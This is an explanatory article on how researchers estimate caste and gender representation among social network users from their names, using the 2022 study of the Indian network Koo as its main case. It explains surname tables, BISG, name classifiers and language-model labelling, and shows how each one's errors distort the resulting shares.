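# Measuring caste and gender representation among a social network's users from their names

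## What does it mean to measure caste and gender representation on a platform?

Caste is a form of social rank that people in India, and many in the Indian diaspora, inherit at birth. Measuring caste and gender representation on a social network means working out how its users divide by caste and by gender, then comparing the result with some wider population. Social networks rarely have data on users' caste and have gender data for only some users, so researchers guess both from the name on each account and count the guesses. *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names* (Vahini, Bantupalli and colleagues, 2022) did this for Koo, an Indian social network, and concluded that upper-caste men had far more voice there than anyone else.

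### Jati and the official categories

In daily life, an Indian's caste is a jati, a hereditary community whose members mostly marry one another. Only about 5% of Indian marriages join people from different caste groups, according to a survey figure cited in *Smart, Responsible, and Upper Caste Only* (Rajadesingan, Mahalingam and Jurgens, 2019). In *Caste Aside?*, Bhupatiraju, Chen and colleagues describe jatis as differing in naming customs, occupation, property, diet, gender norms and ritual. The state of Bihar alone has hundreds of jatis, and India has thousands.

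British colonial officials made caste an official identity and used it to decide who could join the army and the bureaucracy. After independence the constitution banned caste discrimination, but it also let the state favour disadvantaged communities through reservation, which sets aside a fixed fraction of places in public education and government employment. For this purpose the state sorts jatis into categories. The Scheduled Castes (SC) are communities that other castes treated as untouchable, and many of their members call themselves Dalits. The Scheduled Tribes (ST) are indigenous communities, most of which stood outside the caste order. The Other Backward Classes (OBC) are a broad middle group, many of them farmers and artisans, that the state counts as socially and educationally disadvantaged. Everyone else belongs to the General category, in practice mostly upper castes such as Brahmins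 and Rajputs. For central government posts filled by open national competition, the quotas are 15% for SC, 7.5% for ST and 27% for OBC, according to *Vacancies of Reserved Category* (Ministry of Personnel, Public Grievances and Pensions, 2024).

Poorer members of the General category now have a quota too. *The Constitution (One Hundred and Third Amendment) Act, 2019* allows the state to set aside up to 10% of places for "economically weaker sections" outside the SC, ST and OBC lists. The Hindu reported that the Supreme Court upheld it by three votes to two. Eligibility depends on family income and similar indicators rather than community, so a poor Brahmin who gets such a place still counts as General in any study of caste. In these studies, "reserved" means SC, ST and OBC together.

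That merger hides large differences among Reserved users. In Bihar the OBC list includes the Yadavs, a farming community that has acquired land and, as Bhupatiraju and colleagues note, now holds considerable political power. A Yadav landowner and a Dalit labourer on his fields are both Reserved. A network could have a sizeable Reserved share but almost no Dalits if nearly all its Reserved users came from communities like the Yadavs. The General category is mixed as well. Administratively, it covers anyone who is on no list, including many Muslims and Christians, although Vahini and colleagues describe it as upper-caste people who faced no historical discrimination.

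A jati can also belong to different categories in different places. Sharma (2026) explains in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027* that OBC is an administrative category, not the name of a caste. The national commission keeps the central OBC list state by state, and the states keep their own lists. Chandramouli (2026), who ran India's 2011 census, writes in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* that the central and state lists do not fully match. The same person can therefore be OBC when applying for a state job and General when applying for a central one. Category also depends on religion. Only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can have SC status, so a Dalit family that converts to Christianity loses it, though some states then count converts as OBC. Better-off OBC families, known as the creamy layer, cannot use the OBC quota and may appear as General in application records.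 Even a researcher who knew every user's jati would need each user's state and religion to assign the category.

### What an Indian name contains

The parts of a name and their order vary across India. In the Hindi-speaking north, a hereditary surname usually comes last and is commonly the name or title of a caste. Gujarati and Marathi speakers put the father's given name in the middle, and a married woman often puts her husband's there. Telugu speakers write the family name first and sometimes add a caste name at the end. For example, Neelam is the family name of the former president Neelam Sanjiva Reddy, and Reddy is his caste. Many Tamils have no surname. The R in R. Karthik stands for his father's name, Ravichandran, and may become a last name when he applies for a passport. Most Tamils gave up their caste surnames from the 1930s onward under the influence of the anti-caste Dravidian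 movement. Some Indians use only one name.

Muslims in the north mostly follow Islamic naming conventions. Catholics in Goa have Portuguese surnames such as Fernandes and D'Souza, while Christians in Kerala often combine a baptismal name with the name of their father or family house. Sikhs typically have a unisex first name, followed by Singh for men or Kaur for women, and sometimes by a sub-caste name.

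Software that expects a first name and a last name in fixed positions will misread many of these names. Vahini and colleagues point out that the same person may be Jolly Abraham in one state and Abraham Jolly in another, and that a woman's full name may contain her father's. So they gave their classifier the whole name instead of splitting it into parts.

Indians routinely infer caste from surnames. Das and Copeman (2015), in *On Names in South Asia*, quote a novel by Amitav Ghosh in which the narrator reflects that in Bengal one could usually tell a stranger's religion, caste and village from their name. Bhupatiraju and colleagues tested this informally in Patna, the capital of Bihar, by showing a list of surnames to a dozen elderly women who had lived in the state all their lives. The women all recognised the Muslim names, identified Ojha, Pande and Upadhyaya as upper-caste, and placed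 Yadav among the OBCs at once. But nearly all of them said that certain Hindu names told them nothing about caste. Kumar is a well-known example of such a caste-neutral name. The test was small and limited to one city, but it gives a fair picture of the problem because these women were about the best-informed judges one could ask.

Caste is harder to infer from names across India than within Bihar. In *Secularism's Names*, Copeman gives the examples of Nayak, a surname that marks different castes in different regions, and Chaudhary, which Hindus and Muslims share. Castes have also changed their names. When colonial census-takers began to record and standardise caste names, castes competed to adopt names of higher standing. Later, as Das and Copeman describe, the prospect of reserved places led groups to agitate for changes in the opposite direction. Some people also choose names that keep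 others from guessing their caste. Tarksheel, a rationalist organisation in Punjab, admits only members who drop their caste surname. One Dalit Christian whom Copeman knew had picked a surname with different caste associations in different regions, and was pleased that some people took him for a Brahmin and others for an OBC.

Gender is easier to infer from a name than caste, because most given names are used for only one sex and some name parts, such as Kumari, Devi and Kaur, are used by women. But initials and Sikh first names don't indicate gender, and a woman's name can mislead if it includes her father's or husband's name. Marriage may change a woman's first name as well as her surname. An essay in Anthropology News describes a wedding ritual in which a bride called Madhavi is renamed Prabha. Because few marriages cross caste lines, a husband's surname seldom misleads about his wife's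 caste, but her account may no longer match her school records. Vahini and colleagues used only the labels male and female, so their method could not correctly classify a user who is neither.

### Accounts, posts and audiences

"Women are underrepresented on this network" can mean that few women have accounts, that the women who have accounts post little, or that they post often but few people see their posts. Each of these can be true without the others, and the remedies differ. Women may lack accounts because they can't afford a phone or because their families won't let them join. Their posts may get few readers because the network's software recommends them less often or because fewer users choose to follow them.

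Vahini and colleagues treated accounts and audience as separate questions. To measure audience, they multiplied each user's follower count by their number of posts, then added up the results within each group. They called this total the group's voice. A user with 50 followers and 10 posts contributes 500. Voice measures possible audience, since nobody's followers read everything. It is also very sensitive to celebrities. A film star with a million followers and 100 posts contributes as much as 200,000 users with 50 followers and 10 posts each.

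For accounts, the usual summary is the representation ratio, which is a group's share of users divided by its share of a stated comparison population. Suppose 300 of a network's 1,000 users are women. If women are 50% of the country's adults, their representation ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that women were as common on the network as among adults. If women are only 40% of the country's smartphone owners, their ratio against that population is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The first ratio includes the effect of women owning fewer smartphones and the second excludes it, so a ratio means little without its comparison population.

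The numerator also needs care. Rajadesingan and colleagues collected 411,292 profiles from Shaadi.com and kept 313,308 of them for analysis. Shaadi.com is a matrimonial site where members state their caste, so the researchers did not have to infer it from names. Scheduled Castes made up 10.84% of the Hindu profiles, against an estimated 21.2% of the population, a ratio of about 0.5. For Brahmins the figures were 16.62% and 5.2%, a ratio of about 3.2. But the site returned at most 600 profiles per search, and the researchers searched by combinations of age, gender, caste and height, so large groups may have reached this limit more often than small ones. The shares therefore describe the profiles collected, which are not quite the same as the site's membership.

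The caste makeup of the comparison population is itself uncertain. Chandramouli points out that estimates of the OBC population are still based on the 1931 census. The 2027 census is the first since independence to record castes outside the SC and ST lists.

### Labels and their errors

Shaadi.com asks for caste because many of its members want to search by it. An ordinary social network has no such use for caste data, and asking for it would also frighten people. In a survey of Dalits in the United States that Rajadesingan and colleagues cite, half of the respondents feared that others would find out their caste. Gender, by contrast, is a familiar field on sign-up forms, often an optional one, and advertisers like to choose audiences by it.

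Even if a network asked users their caste, the answers would be hard to use. In India's 2011 Socio-Economic and Caste Census, people stated their caste in their own words. Chandramouli recalls that this produced several hundred thousand distinct entries, including spelling variants, surnames, clans, sects and occupations. The government published the economic findings but never released the caste data.

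But a fairness audit, which checks whether a system treats groups differently, needs labels of some kind. An auditor might check whether the recommendation software shows women's posts to fewer people than similar posts by men, or whether moderators wrongly delete more posts by Dalits. A Reserved label is too coarse for the second question because it combines Dalits with OBCs, who are far more numerous.

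The auditor also has to decide whose view of a person's caste matters. Copeman describes an experiment in which the researchers Thorat and Attewell answered Indian job advertisements with equally qualified CVs under different names. Applicants with recognisably Dalit, low-caste or Muslim names heard back far less often. Employers reacted to the caste they read into a name, whether or not they were right, so a label inferred from the name may be close to what an auditor needs to study this kind of discrimination. But a count of representation is wrong if it puts a Dalit user with an upper-caste surname in the General category, because she is still Dalit.

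To say how wrong, researchers compare the inferred labels with the true categories in a table called a confusion matrix. Take ten users, five Reserved and five General, and a method that labels them from their names:

| | Labelled Reserved | Labelled General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly Reserved | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Truly General | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Sensitivity is the fraction of a group's true members whom the method labels as members. For the Reserved group, it is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Specificity is the fraction of non-members whom the method labels as non-members, which here is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The chance that a Reserved label is right is a separate measure. Four people received that label and three of them belong to the group, so it is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

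Studies often publish only accuracy, the fraction of all labels that are correct. The method in the table has an accuracy of 7 out of 10 and counts four Reserved users, when there are actually five. A method that labelled all five Reserved users correctly but only two of the five General users would have the same accuracy, yet it would count eight Reserved users. To tell whether a method overcounts or undercounts a group, readers need its sensitivity and specificity separately.

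Both come from people whose category the researcher knows without looking at the name. The natural source is a record in which people had a reason to state their category. Vahini and colleagues used the results of a national entrance examination for engineering colleges, which list each candidate's caste category. But applicants to engineering colleges are not a representative sample of a social network's users, so error rates measured on the applicants may not hold for the users.

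## How is a group's share of users estimated from names?

A researcher who has only users' names needs an outside source that links names to castes. This may be a government table, a set of labelled names for training a model, or a large language model whose training text contained names alongside castes. The researcher uses the source to guess each user's caste, then calculates a group's share from the guesses. This last step can bias the result even when every guess is as good as the name allows.

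### Surname tables

The simplest method is to look up each surname in a table of how many of its bearers belong to each caste group. Laohaprapanon and Sood's *outkast*, a free software package, includes one for India. They took the last names of more than 140 million people in 19 states from the 2011 Socio-Economic and Caste Census. They dropped surnames shared by fewer than 1,000 households, then counted how many bearers of each remaining surname were SC, ST or neither. The last group, labelled "other", combines OBCs with the General category.

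For example, the table has 2,259,665 people with the surname Lal, of whom 703,595 (31.1%) are SC, 241,846 (10.7%) are ST and 1,314,224 (58.2%) are "other". If the network's Lals resemble those in the census, a user called Lal has a 31.1% chance of being SC and at least a 41.8% chance of being Reserved. The exact chance of being Reserved depends on how many of the "other" Lals are OBC. The table doesn't show this, so it cannot produce a Reserved share like the one that Vahini and colleagues estimated for Koo. Some surnames are much more informative than Lal, such as Agarwal, which is 98.8% "other".

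National proportions can mislead for regional surnames such as Nayak. The table can also give counts by state and birth year, which helps, but finer divisions leave few people in each cell. The August 2026 release of appeler's *Outkast* gives counts only for specific combinations of surname, state and birth year, and only for those with at least 100 people. These combinations make up 7.5% of all cells but contain 83% of the records. The software returns no answer for other combinations and does not accept surnames in Indian scripts. Its documentation warns users not to label individuals with it.

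### Adding place with Bayes' rule

In the United States, researchers usually estimate race by combining a person's surname with their place of residence, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). A Census Bureau table gives the racial makeup of every surname held by at least 100 people. The 2010 edition has about 160,000 names, according to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*. Car lenders generally may not record a borrower's race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau infers it this way when it checks them for discrimination, according to its report *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*.

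Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula as

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s is a surname and g is a place. P(r | s) is the fraction of people with the surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the fraction of the whole group that lives in the place. The denominator sums over all groups so that the probabilities add up to 1.

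Suppose someone called Smith lives in a neighbourhood with only White and Black residents. In the census table, 73.35% of Smiths are White and 22.22% are Black, so White would be the better guess from the name alone. Now suppose the neighbourhood has 1 in every 100,000 of the country's White people and 8 in every 100,000 of its Black people. Leaving out the factor of 100,000, which cancels, the White term is 0.7335 × 1 = 0.7335 and the Black term is 0.2222 × 8 = 1.7776. Dividing each term by their sum gives a 29% chance that this Smith is White and a 71% chance that they are Black.

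Multiplying the two parts is valid only if surname and place are independent within each racial group. For example, Black Americans named Smith must be as likely as other Black Americans to live in a given neighbourhood. Xin and colleagues call this assumption strong and often implausible, since relatives with the same surname may live near one another. An extended version of BISG also multiplies in the first name, and assumes that it is independent of surname and place within each group.

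The assumption suits caste less well than race, because an OBC surname that is common in Bihar may hardly exist in Tamil Nadu. Multiplying a national surname table by each state's OBC share would therefore give wrong answers for many names. Counting a surname's bearers directly within each state, as *outkast* does, avoids the assumption but leaves some combinations of surname and state with no data. India also lacks the up-to-date counts of OBCs by place that BISG would need.

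Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *lBISG*, found a way to do without the surname table. They start with a list of typical names for each group, which a language model can supply, and use the lists to sort all names into clusters of similar ones. Then they work out from geography how common each cluster is within each group. Suppose a cluster covers 4% of residents in a district that is 10% SC and 8% in a district that is 30% SC. If a is the fraction of SC people with such names and b the fraction of everyone else, then

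0.1a + 0.9b = 0.04
0.3a + 0.7b = 0.08

The solution is a = 22% and b = 2%, so the cluster is far more common among SCs. The calculation did not use any individual's caste. Chasalow and colleagues tested the method on American voters, the 1900 US census and Lebanese voters, whose religious sect is on record, and got accuracy comparable to BISG's. They did not test it on caste. The method requires names and places to be independent within each group, so for caste it would probably work better within one state than across India.

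### Models trained on labelled names

A table gives no result for a name it does not contain. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), in *It's All in the Name*, raised this problem with earlier work on religion in South Asia, which relied on dictionaries of names. They instead trained models on the letters of each name.

Such a model splits a name into characters or short pieces, represents each piece as a list of numbers, and combines them in order into a probability for each label. During training, software repeatedly compares these probabilities with the recorded labels for many names and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The model can then label a name that was not in its training data, including a new spelling of a familiar one. Transformer models such as BERT work on the same principle, but have the advantage that their developers first train them on large amounts of ordinary text, before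 researchers continue the training on labelled names. A transformer also processes each piece of a name in the context of the others, which suits the varying order of Indian names.

Some tools combine a table of names with a model. appeler's *About naampy* describes a package that infers gender from first names, using electoral rolls from 31 Indian states and union territories. If a name is in the rolls, the package returns the fraction of people with that name who are women. Otherwise, a neural network predicts that fraction from the name's letters, and the package labels the name female if the prediction is at least one half. On test names, the predicted fraction was typically off by 0.22. The rolls list only adults and may underrepresent poor people and minorities.

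These models are well suited to predicting religion. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi traced their model's decisions to particular letters and found that the patterns came from the linguistic origins of the names. Two Hindu castes in the same district usually speak the same language, so the letters in their names are probably less useful for telling them apart. Vahini and colleagues trained similar models on Indian names and got about 97% accuracy for gender but only about 73% for distinguishing the Reserved and General categories. Adding the person's state improved that by only about two points.

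A trained model's wider coverage can also make it harder to tell which names it has little basis for classifying, because it produces a probability for every name, even one that is caste-neutral or unlike anything in its training data. With a table, researchers can at least see which names are missing.

### Asking a large language model

Researchers can use large language models to classify names without supplying any labelled names. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) gave several models each person's name and district and asked them to choose one of four caste categories: General, OBC, SC or ST. He checked their answers against landowners' jatis in Bihar land records and the official categories of elected village heads in Rajasthan.

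The best model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, was right for 75.3% of the Bihar names but only 57.7% of the Rajasthan ones. Random guessing would score 25%. Dasanaike's explanation is that many Bihar names include a caste surname, such as Paswan, Chamar or Dusadh for Scheduled Castes, while names in Rajasthan seem to have fewer consistent caste markers. The sensitivities for each category, in per cent, fit this:

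| True category | Gemini, Bihar | Gemini, Rajasthan | Qwen3.5-Plus, Bihar | Qwen3.5-Plus, Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 93.3 | 56.0 | 49.3 | 5.3 |
| ST | 68.0 | 66.7 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| OBC | 68.0 | 61.3 | 22.7 | 4.0 |
| General | 72.0 | 46.7 | 37.3 | 2.7 |
| Overall | 75.3 | 57.7 | 51.7 | 27.3 |

Gemini's largest drop between the two states is for Scheduled Castes, from 93.3% to 56.0%. Qwen3.5-Plus, a Chinese model, did little better than chance in Rajasthan. It got nearly every ST village head right and nearly everyone else wrong, so it must have answered ST for most of the sample. A researcher who counted its labels would conclude that Rajasthan's village heads were overwhelmingly tribal.

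The score was much higher on an easier task, in which Gemini distinguished SC from ST members of India's parliament. India reserves some seats for each group, and Gemini was 99.2% accurate for the 131 members elected to these seats in 2024. This is weak evidence of how accurate it would be for ordinary users, because it had only two options to choose from and its training text may have included the caste of these national politicians.

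A newer model or longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better labels. Dasanaike ran 35 models on American voters, using samples with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. With its reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini labeled 73% of them correctly. With reasoning set to high, it labeled 91% of the voters White, though only 25% were, and its accuracy fell to 33%. Changing that one setting would therefore give a very different estimate of a network's makeup.

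Language models can also play a smaller part. In *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth*, Dutta, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which Indian businesses had owners of the same jati as local politicians. They used language technology to process the names, but took the links between surnames and jatis from the People of India Project, a published survey of Indian communities. Because the survey is published, other researchers can look up why a surname was assigned to a caste.

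### Turning guesses into a share

The obvious way to estimate a group's share is to give each user the most probable label and count the labels, which researchers call classify and count. For example, a network might have 500 users called Lal and 500 called Patel. According to *outkast*, Patels are 0.8% SC, 15.0% ST and 84.3% other. "Other" is the most probable label for both surnames, so classify and count yields no SC or ST users.

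The alternative is to add up the probabilities. Each Lal counts as 0.311 of an SC user and each Patel as 0.008 of one, and so on for the other categories:

| | SC | ST | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Summed probabilities | 159 | 128 | 712 |

The second row matches, within rounding, what the census proportions imply for such a network. Summing the probabilities doesn't improve any individual guess or identify which Lals are SC. But classify and count misclassifies every SC Lal in the same way, while the sum includes each Lal's probability of being SC in the total. Classify and count tends to underestimate groups whose members share surnames with a larger group, as many Dalits and OBCs with caste-neutral names do.

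Chasalow and colleagues compared the two approaches using BISG probabilities for every voter in Florida's voter file, which records voters' self-reported race. Classify and count put the White share 5.8 percentage points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. Averaging the same probabilities put the White share 1.4 points too low and the Black share 0.8 points too low. Across all five racial categories, the average error was 2.3 points with classify and count and 1.0 point with averaging. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* summed BISG probabilities in the same way to estimate the racial makeup of claimants in Washington State, and cautioned that the method is not designed to assign a race to individual records.

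The sum is right only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the users given a 70% probability of being SC are in fact SC. Most commercial language models return only labels, without probabilities. GPT-4o does return probabilities, but Dasanaike found them overconfident. For Florida voters, they were off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for BISG. He reduced the error to 3 points by training a simple statistical model on a language model's labels and using the simple model's probabilities instead.

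Counting a language model's labels can still work well when names differ sharply between groups. Dasanaike had Gemini label people from India's voter rolls by religion and added up the labels. The resulting shares were 80.2% Hindu, against 79.8% in the census, and 13.9% Muslim, against 14.2%.

His results for Nepal are more relevant to caste, because the Nepali census counts individual castes and ethnic groups. Gemini's estimates were off by 1.3 percentage points on average, but it put the Chhetri, a high caste and the country's largest group, at 20.8% instead of 16.6%. Another model, GLM-5-Turbo, put the Chhetri at 49.8% and the Kami, a Dalit caste, at 2.6% instead of 4.8%. On a network whose users matched Nepal's population, GLM-5-Turbo's labels would make the Chhetri share look three times its true size and the Kami share about half.

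### When users differ from the population

Summed probabilities can misestimate a group's share of a social network because they come from a reference population, usually the whole country, which may be quite different from the network's users. Facebook's data team faced this problem in 2009, when it tried to estimate the racial makeup of the site's American users, whom it had never asked about race. In its post *How Diverse is Facebook?*, the team explained that 10,000 Smiths chosen at random from the country should include 7,335 White and 2,222 Black people. But if Facebook's users were mostly White, a larger share of its Smiths would be White.

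An invented example with caste shows how large the error can be. Suppose SCs are 20% of a country's people, and half of them have a surname from a certain list, as do 10% of everyone else. Of every 100 people, 10 are SCs with a listed surname and 8 are others with one, so a person with a listed surname has a 10 / 18 = 56% chance of being SC. A person with an unlisted surname has a 10 / 82 = 12% chance.

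Suppose a network has 1,000 users, of whom only 50 are SC. If listed surnames are as common in each group as they are nationally, 25 SC users and 95 others have one, for a total of 120. Summing the national probabilities gives an estimate of 120 × 0.556 + 880 × 0.122 = 174 SC users. The estimated representation ratio is then 17.4% / 20% = 0.87, while the true ratio is 5% / 20% = 0.25. The network would look close to representative even though its SC share is a quarter of the national share. Summing probabilities from a reference population tends to move every group's ratio towards 1, especially when names are weak indicators of caste.

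The sum does not adjust each user's probability for the fact that only 12% of the users have a listed surname, compared with 18% of the country. The researcher can make this adjustment by using 17.4% as a new starting estimate of the SC share. A listed surname then means a 51% chance of being SC instead of 56%. Recalculating every user's probability and summing again gives 15.4%. Further rounds bring the estimate down to 5%, the only SC share at which 12% of users would have a listed surname. At that share, a listed surname means a 21% chance of being SC.

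This is the idea behind the mixture model that Facebook's researchers used. Chang, Rosenn and colleagues (2010), in *ePluribus*, describe the users as a mixture of ethnic groups in unknown proportions. In the model, each user first gets an ethnicity at random according to those proportions, then a surname according to how common it is in that ethnicity, and then a first name in the same way. The probability that a user belongs to group r is therefore proportional to

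θ(r) × P(surname | r) × P(first name | r)

where θ(r) is the group's share of all users. The surname frequencies come from the census. The model has to estimate the shares, the first-name frequencies and each user's ethnicity together, and Chang and colleagues did this with an approximate method, since an exact solution was out of reach. Along the way the model found first names typical of each group, such as Latoya for Black users, Rahul for Asian users and Javier for Hispanic users.

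How well a surname indicates race depends on the composition of the population. Lee, for example, is common among both Asian and Black Americans, and many White Americans have it too. Chang and colleagues found that census proportions would have overestimated the number of Black Lees on Facebook and underestimated the number of Asian ones, because Asian Americans were especially likely to use the site. Their model's estimate for Lee also changed over the years as Facebook's membership changed. Among Florida's voters, most Lees are White or Black, as Chasalow and colleagues note, so any fixed label for the name would fail for either Facebook's users or Florida's voters.

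To test the model, Chang and colleagues collected 77,954 profiles from Myspace, a rival network where users stated their own ethnicity. They compared the profiles' true ethnic makeup with four estimates: their model with surnames only, their model with full names, the summed census probabilities, and the ethnic makeup of American households with internet access. The last two overestimated the White share and underestimated the Black and Asian shares. Both versions of the model came much closer, and full names gave more accurate estimates than surnames alone, mainly because they helped distinguish Black users from White users.

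The test conditions favoured the model. Chang and colleagues found the profiles by searching Myspace for each ethnicity in turn, and they acknowledge that the resulting sample is unlikely to mirror the site's membership. National probabilities do badly on samples with an unusual makeup. The test is still relevant because a network with an unusual membership poses the same problem.

Using the model, Chang and colleagues found that Asian Americans had been overrepresented on Facebook since 2005 compared with households that had internet access. Hispanic people had once been only 40% as likely as White people to be on the site, but that figure started climbing in early 2007 and had reached 80% by the end of 2009. By then, Black people were about as likely as White people to be users. Facebook had no self-reported data on race to check these results against. The researchers also had no formal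 account of how errors in the names would affect the estimates, and they left out American Indians, who have no distinctive surnames in the census table. Only 4.4% of people named Lowery, the most indicative common surname, are American Indian.

The same approach could work for SC and ST users of an Indian network, because *outkast*'s counts show how common each surname is within each group and among everyone else. It could not separate OBC users from General ones. It would also work only if the network's SC users had the same mix of surnames as SCs in general. If Dalits called Kumar are more likely to join than Dalits called Paswan, the network will have few recognisably Dalit surnames, and the model will underestimate the number of Dalit users.

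## What did the study of Koo find?

Vahini and colleagues used classify and count on the names of Koo's users, and estimated that about 14% were women and about 14% belonged to the Reserved categories. The accounts date from early March 2021, when Koo was a year old. It had nearly doubled in size in two months, largely because Indian ministers were promoting it.

### Koo and its government backers

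Koo was a microblogging site like Twitter, with posts of up to 400 characters. It opened in Bangalore in March 2020 with only Kannada, the main language of the surrounding state, and later added Hindi, English and other Indian languages. In August 2020 it tied for second place among social networks in a government competition for Indian apps, according to MyGov's *Weaving the “AatmaNirbhar” Narrative* (2020). Prime Minister Narendra Modi described it in a radio address that year.

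Koo's big surge came in February 2021, after Twitter refused to comply in full with a government order to remove more than 1,100 accounts and posts. The government had accused them of spreading misinformation about farmers' protests. Cabinet ministers, officials and supporters of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) then moved to Koo overnight, according to the BBC's *India's X alternative Koo to shut down services*. Phartiyal, writing for Reuters that week, reported Koo's claim that downloads had risen tenfold in two days to more than 3 million. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated 2.5 million Indian downloads in the first two weeks of February, up from 151,000 in the previous two weeks, according to IBEF's *Koo gains popularity with Indian leaders* (2021). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology denied that the government had directed officials to join, in a written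 answer to parliament titled *Government Functionaries on Social Media* (2021).

So Koo's users in March 2021 were an unusual group. *The Koo Dataset* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2024) cites earlier research that found about 80% of the politicians on Koo belonged to the BJP. If women or Reserved users were scarce on Koo, this may be partly because of whom the campaign reached. Vahini and colleagues asked whether women and lower castes were less represented in "Indian social networks", but their data cover one network at one moment, and there is little reason to expect the same shares on Facebook or WhatsApp.

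Many Nigerians joined Koo after their government banned Twitter in June 2021, and many Brazilians joined in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Both groups joined too late to be in the data. Koo's founders announced on 3 July 2024 that it would close, and blamed high costs, a shortage of funding and failed talks with possible partners (Rediff Money, *Koo Shuts Down*, 2024). Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli confirm in *How language, culture, and geography shape online dialogue* (2025) that Koo shut down that month.

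### Collecting the accounts

Vahini and colleagues used a dataset of Koo accounts that Singh, Jain and colleagues (2021) had gathered for *What's Kooking?* by snowball sampling between 26 February and 11 March 2021. Singh and colleagues started with Koo's official accounts for each language and the popular accounts that Koo recommended to new users. They downloaded lists of the accounts that followed these accounts and the accounts they followed, then repeated this for each new account they found.

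Singh and colleagues collected 4,061,735 profiles, about 86% of the 4.7 million users that Koo reportedly had at the time. Their method misses accounts with no links to the main network, but they expected few of these to be active. Koo's official Hindi account had 1.88 million followers, so the method could find even someone who signed up, followed only that account and never returned. The profiles cover so much of the network that sampling error hardly matters. Nearly all the uncertainty about caste and gender comes from the labels and from the names that received none.

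About 1.9 million of the users had joined in the first two months of 2021, almost 200,000 of them in the days around 10 February. Koo's early users were mostly Kannada speakers, but by March 2021, 44% of accounts used Hindi, 24% English, 17.5% Kannada and only about 1% Tamil. Singh and colleagues also recorded the gender that some users stated on their profiles, but Koo did not ask about caste.

### Training the models

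To train a gender model, Vahini and colleagues needed names with known genders. The results published by the Central Board of Secondary Education, a national school board, list each pupil's mother and father but not the pupil's gender, so the researchers used the mothers' names as female examples and the fathers' names as male ones. Records of the national engineering entrance examination supplied another 358,522 names of each sex in the same way. Electoral rolls from Delhi, Goa, Daman and six northeastern states added about 22 million entries.

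Parents' names are an odd choice of training examples for a network with young users. Among Koo users who gave their age, the median was 28, while the parents of someone who sat an entrance examination in 2010 were probably in their forties or older. Popular names change over time, so a model trained on parents' names may do worse on those of younger people. The electoral rolls cover adults of all ages, but mainly in places where names differ from those in the Hindi-speaking north.

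The caste model was trained on about 358,500 engineering candidates from 2009 to 2011, of whom 55.5% were General and 44.5% Reserved.

Many candidates share a name, so Vahini and colleagues kept only one copy of each name to prevent it from appearing in both the training set and the test set. They gave each name the label that most of its bearers had, breaking ties arbitrarily, then trained on 70% of the names and tested on the rest. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the published accuracy is the fraction of distinct names, rather than people, that the model labels correctly. Suppose 60 candidates called Amit Kumar are Reserved and 40 are General. The name appears in the data once, as Reserved, so labelling it Reserved counts as correct even though the label is wrong for 40 of the 100 people. The fraction of people labelled correctly is lower wherever people in both groups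 share a name, as they do with common caste-neutral names.

Vahini and colleagues compared eight kinds of model and applied one called MuRIL to Koo. It is a transformer whose developers had already trained it on text in 17 Indian languages, including text transliterated into other scripts. Its accuracy on the test names was as follows:

| Task | Test names | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Parents in school results | 97.1% |
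| Gender | Parents in engineering exam records | 96.0% |
| Gender | Electoral rolls | 92.5% |
| Caste, from name alone | Engineering candidates | 71.9% |
| Caste, from name and state | Engineering candidates | 73.8% |

The gender figures are high for a task in which guessing would score about 50%. For caste, a program that ignored the names and always answered General would be right about 55.5% of the time, because that was the share of candidates who were General. (The share in the test set may differ a little, because the test counted each distinct name once.) MuRIL gets about 16 more names right in every hundred, which removes a little over a third of that program's errors. Names clearly carry some information about caste, but this improvement is a modest basis for a census. Most Koo profiles gave no location, so Vahini and colleagues presumably had to use the version without the state.

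Vahini and colleagues also tested gender models on names from a different source than the training names. Models trained on the electoral rolls still scored 95 to 97% on the school and exam names. Models trained on the school and exam names scored between 78 and 80% on the electoral rolls, which the researchers attribute to the shortage of northeastern names in the school and exam data. They don't specify which of these gender models they used for Koo. If it was one of those trained on parents' names, the 97% in the table may be a poor estimate of its accuracy on Koo.

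No such test was possible for caste, because only the engineering exam recorded it. In the same paper, Vahini and colleagues also estimated the Reserved share among candidates for the medical entrance test and two school examinations. They describe it as "extremely low" in all three, and much higher in the engineering exam. They interpreted this as a real difference in who sat the exams. But the caste model was trained on names from the engineering exam, so it may give too few Reserved labels to names from anywhere else. If so, it would also have underestimated the Reserved share on Koo.

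### Shares of users

Singh and colleagues' dataset had about 4.06 million names, of which Vahini and colleagues list 1,761,958, or 43%, as "valid". They do not define the word. The other 57% may have been in Indian scripts, or single names, or nicknames, or the names of shops and temples. The shares below presumably describe the valid names only. The last two columns are sums of the published figures:

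| Accounts | General men | Reserved men | General women | Reserved women | All women | All Reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.26% | 12.66% | 12.52% | 1.56% | 14.08% | 14.22% |
| Oldest 1% | 67.10% | 12.66% | 17.65% | 2.58% | 20.23% | 15.24% |
| Newest 1% | 73.44% | 13.84% | 11.22% | 1.50% | 12.72% | 15.34% |

Almost three in four labelled Koo users were General men, and fewer than one in sixty were Reserved women. If women are half the population, the representation ratio for all women was 0.28. Vahini and colleagues give no comparison population for the Reserved share, so they have no representation ratio for caste.

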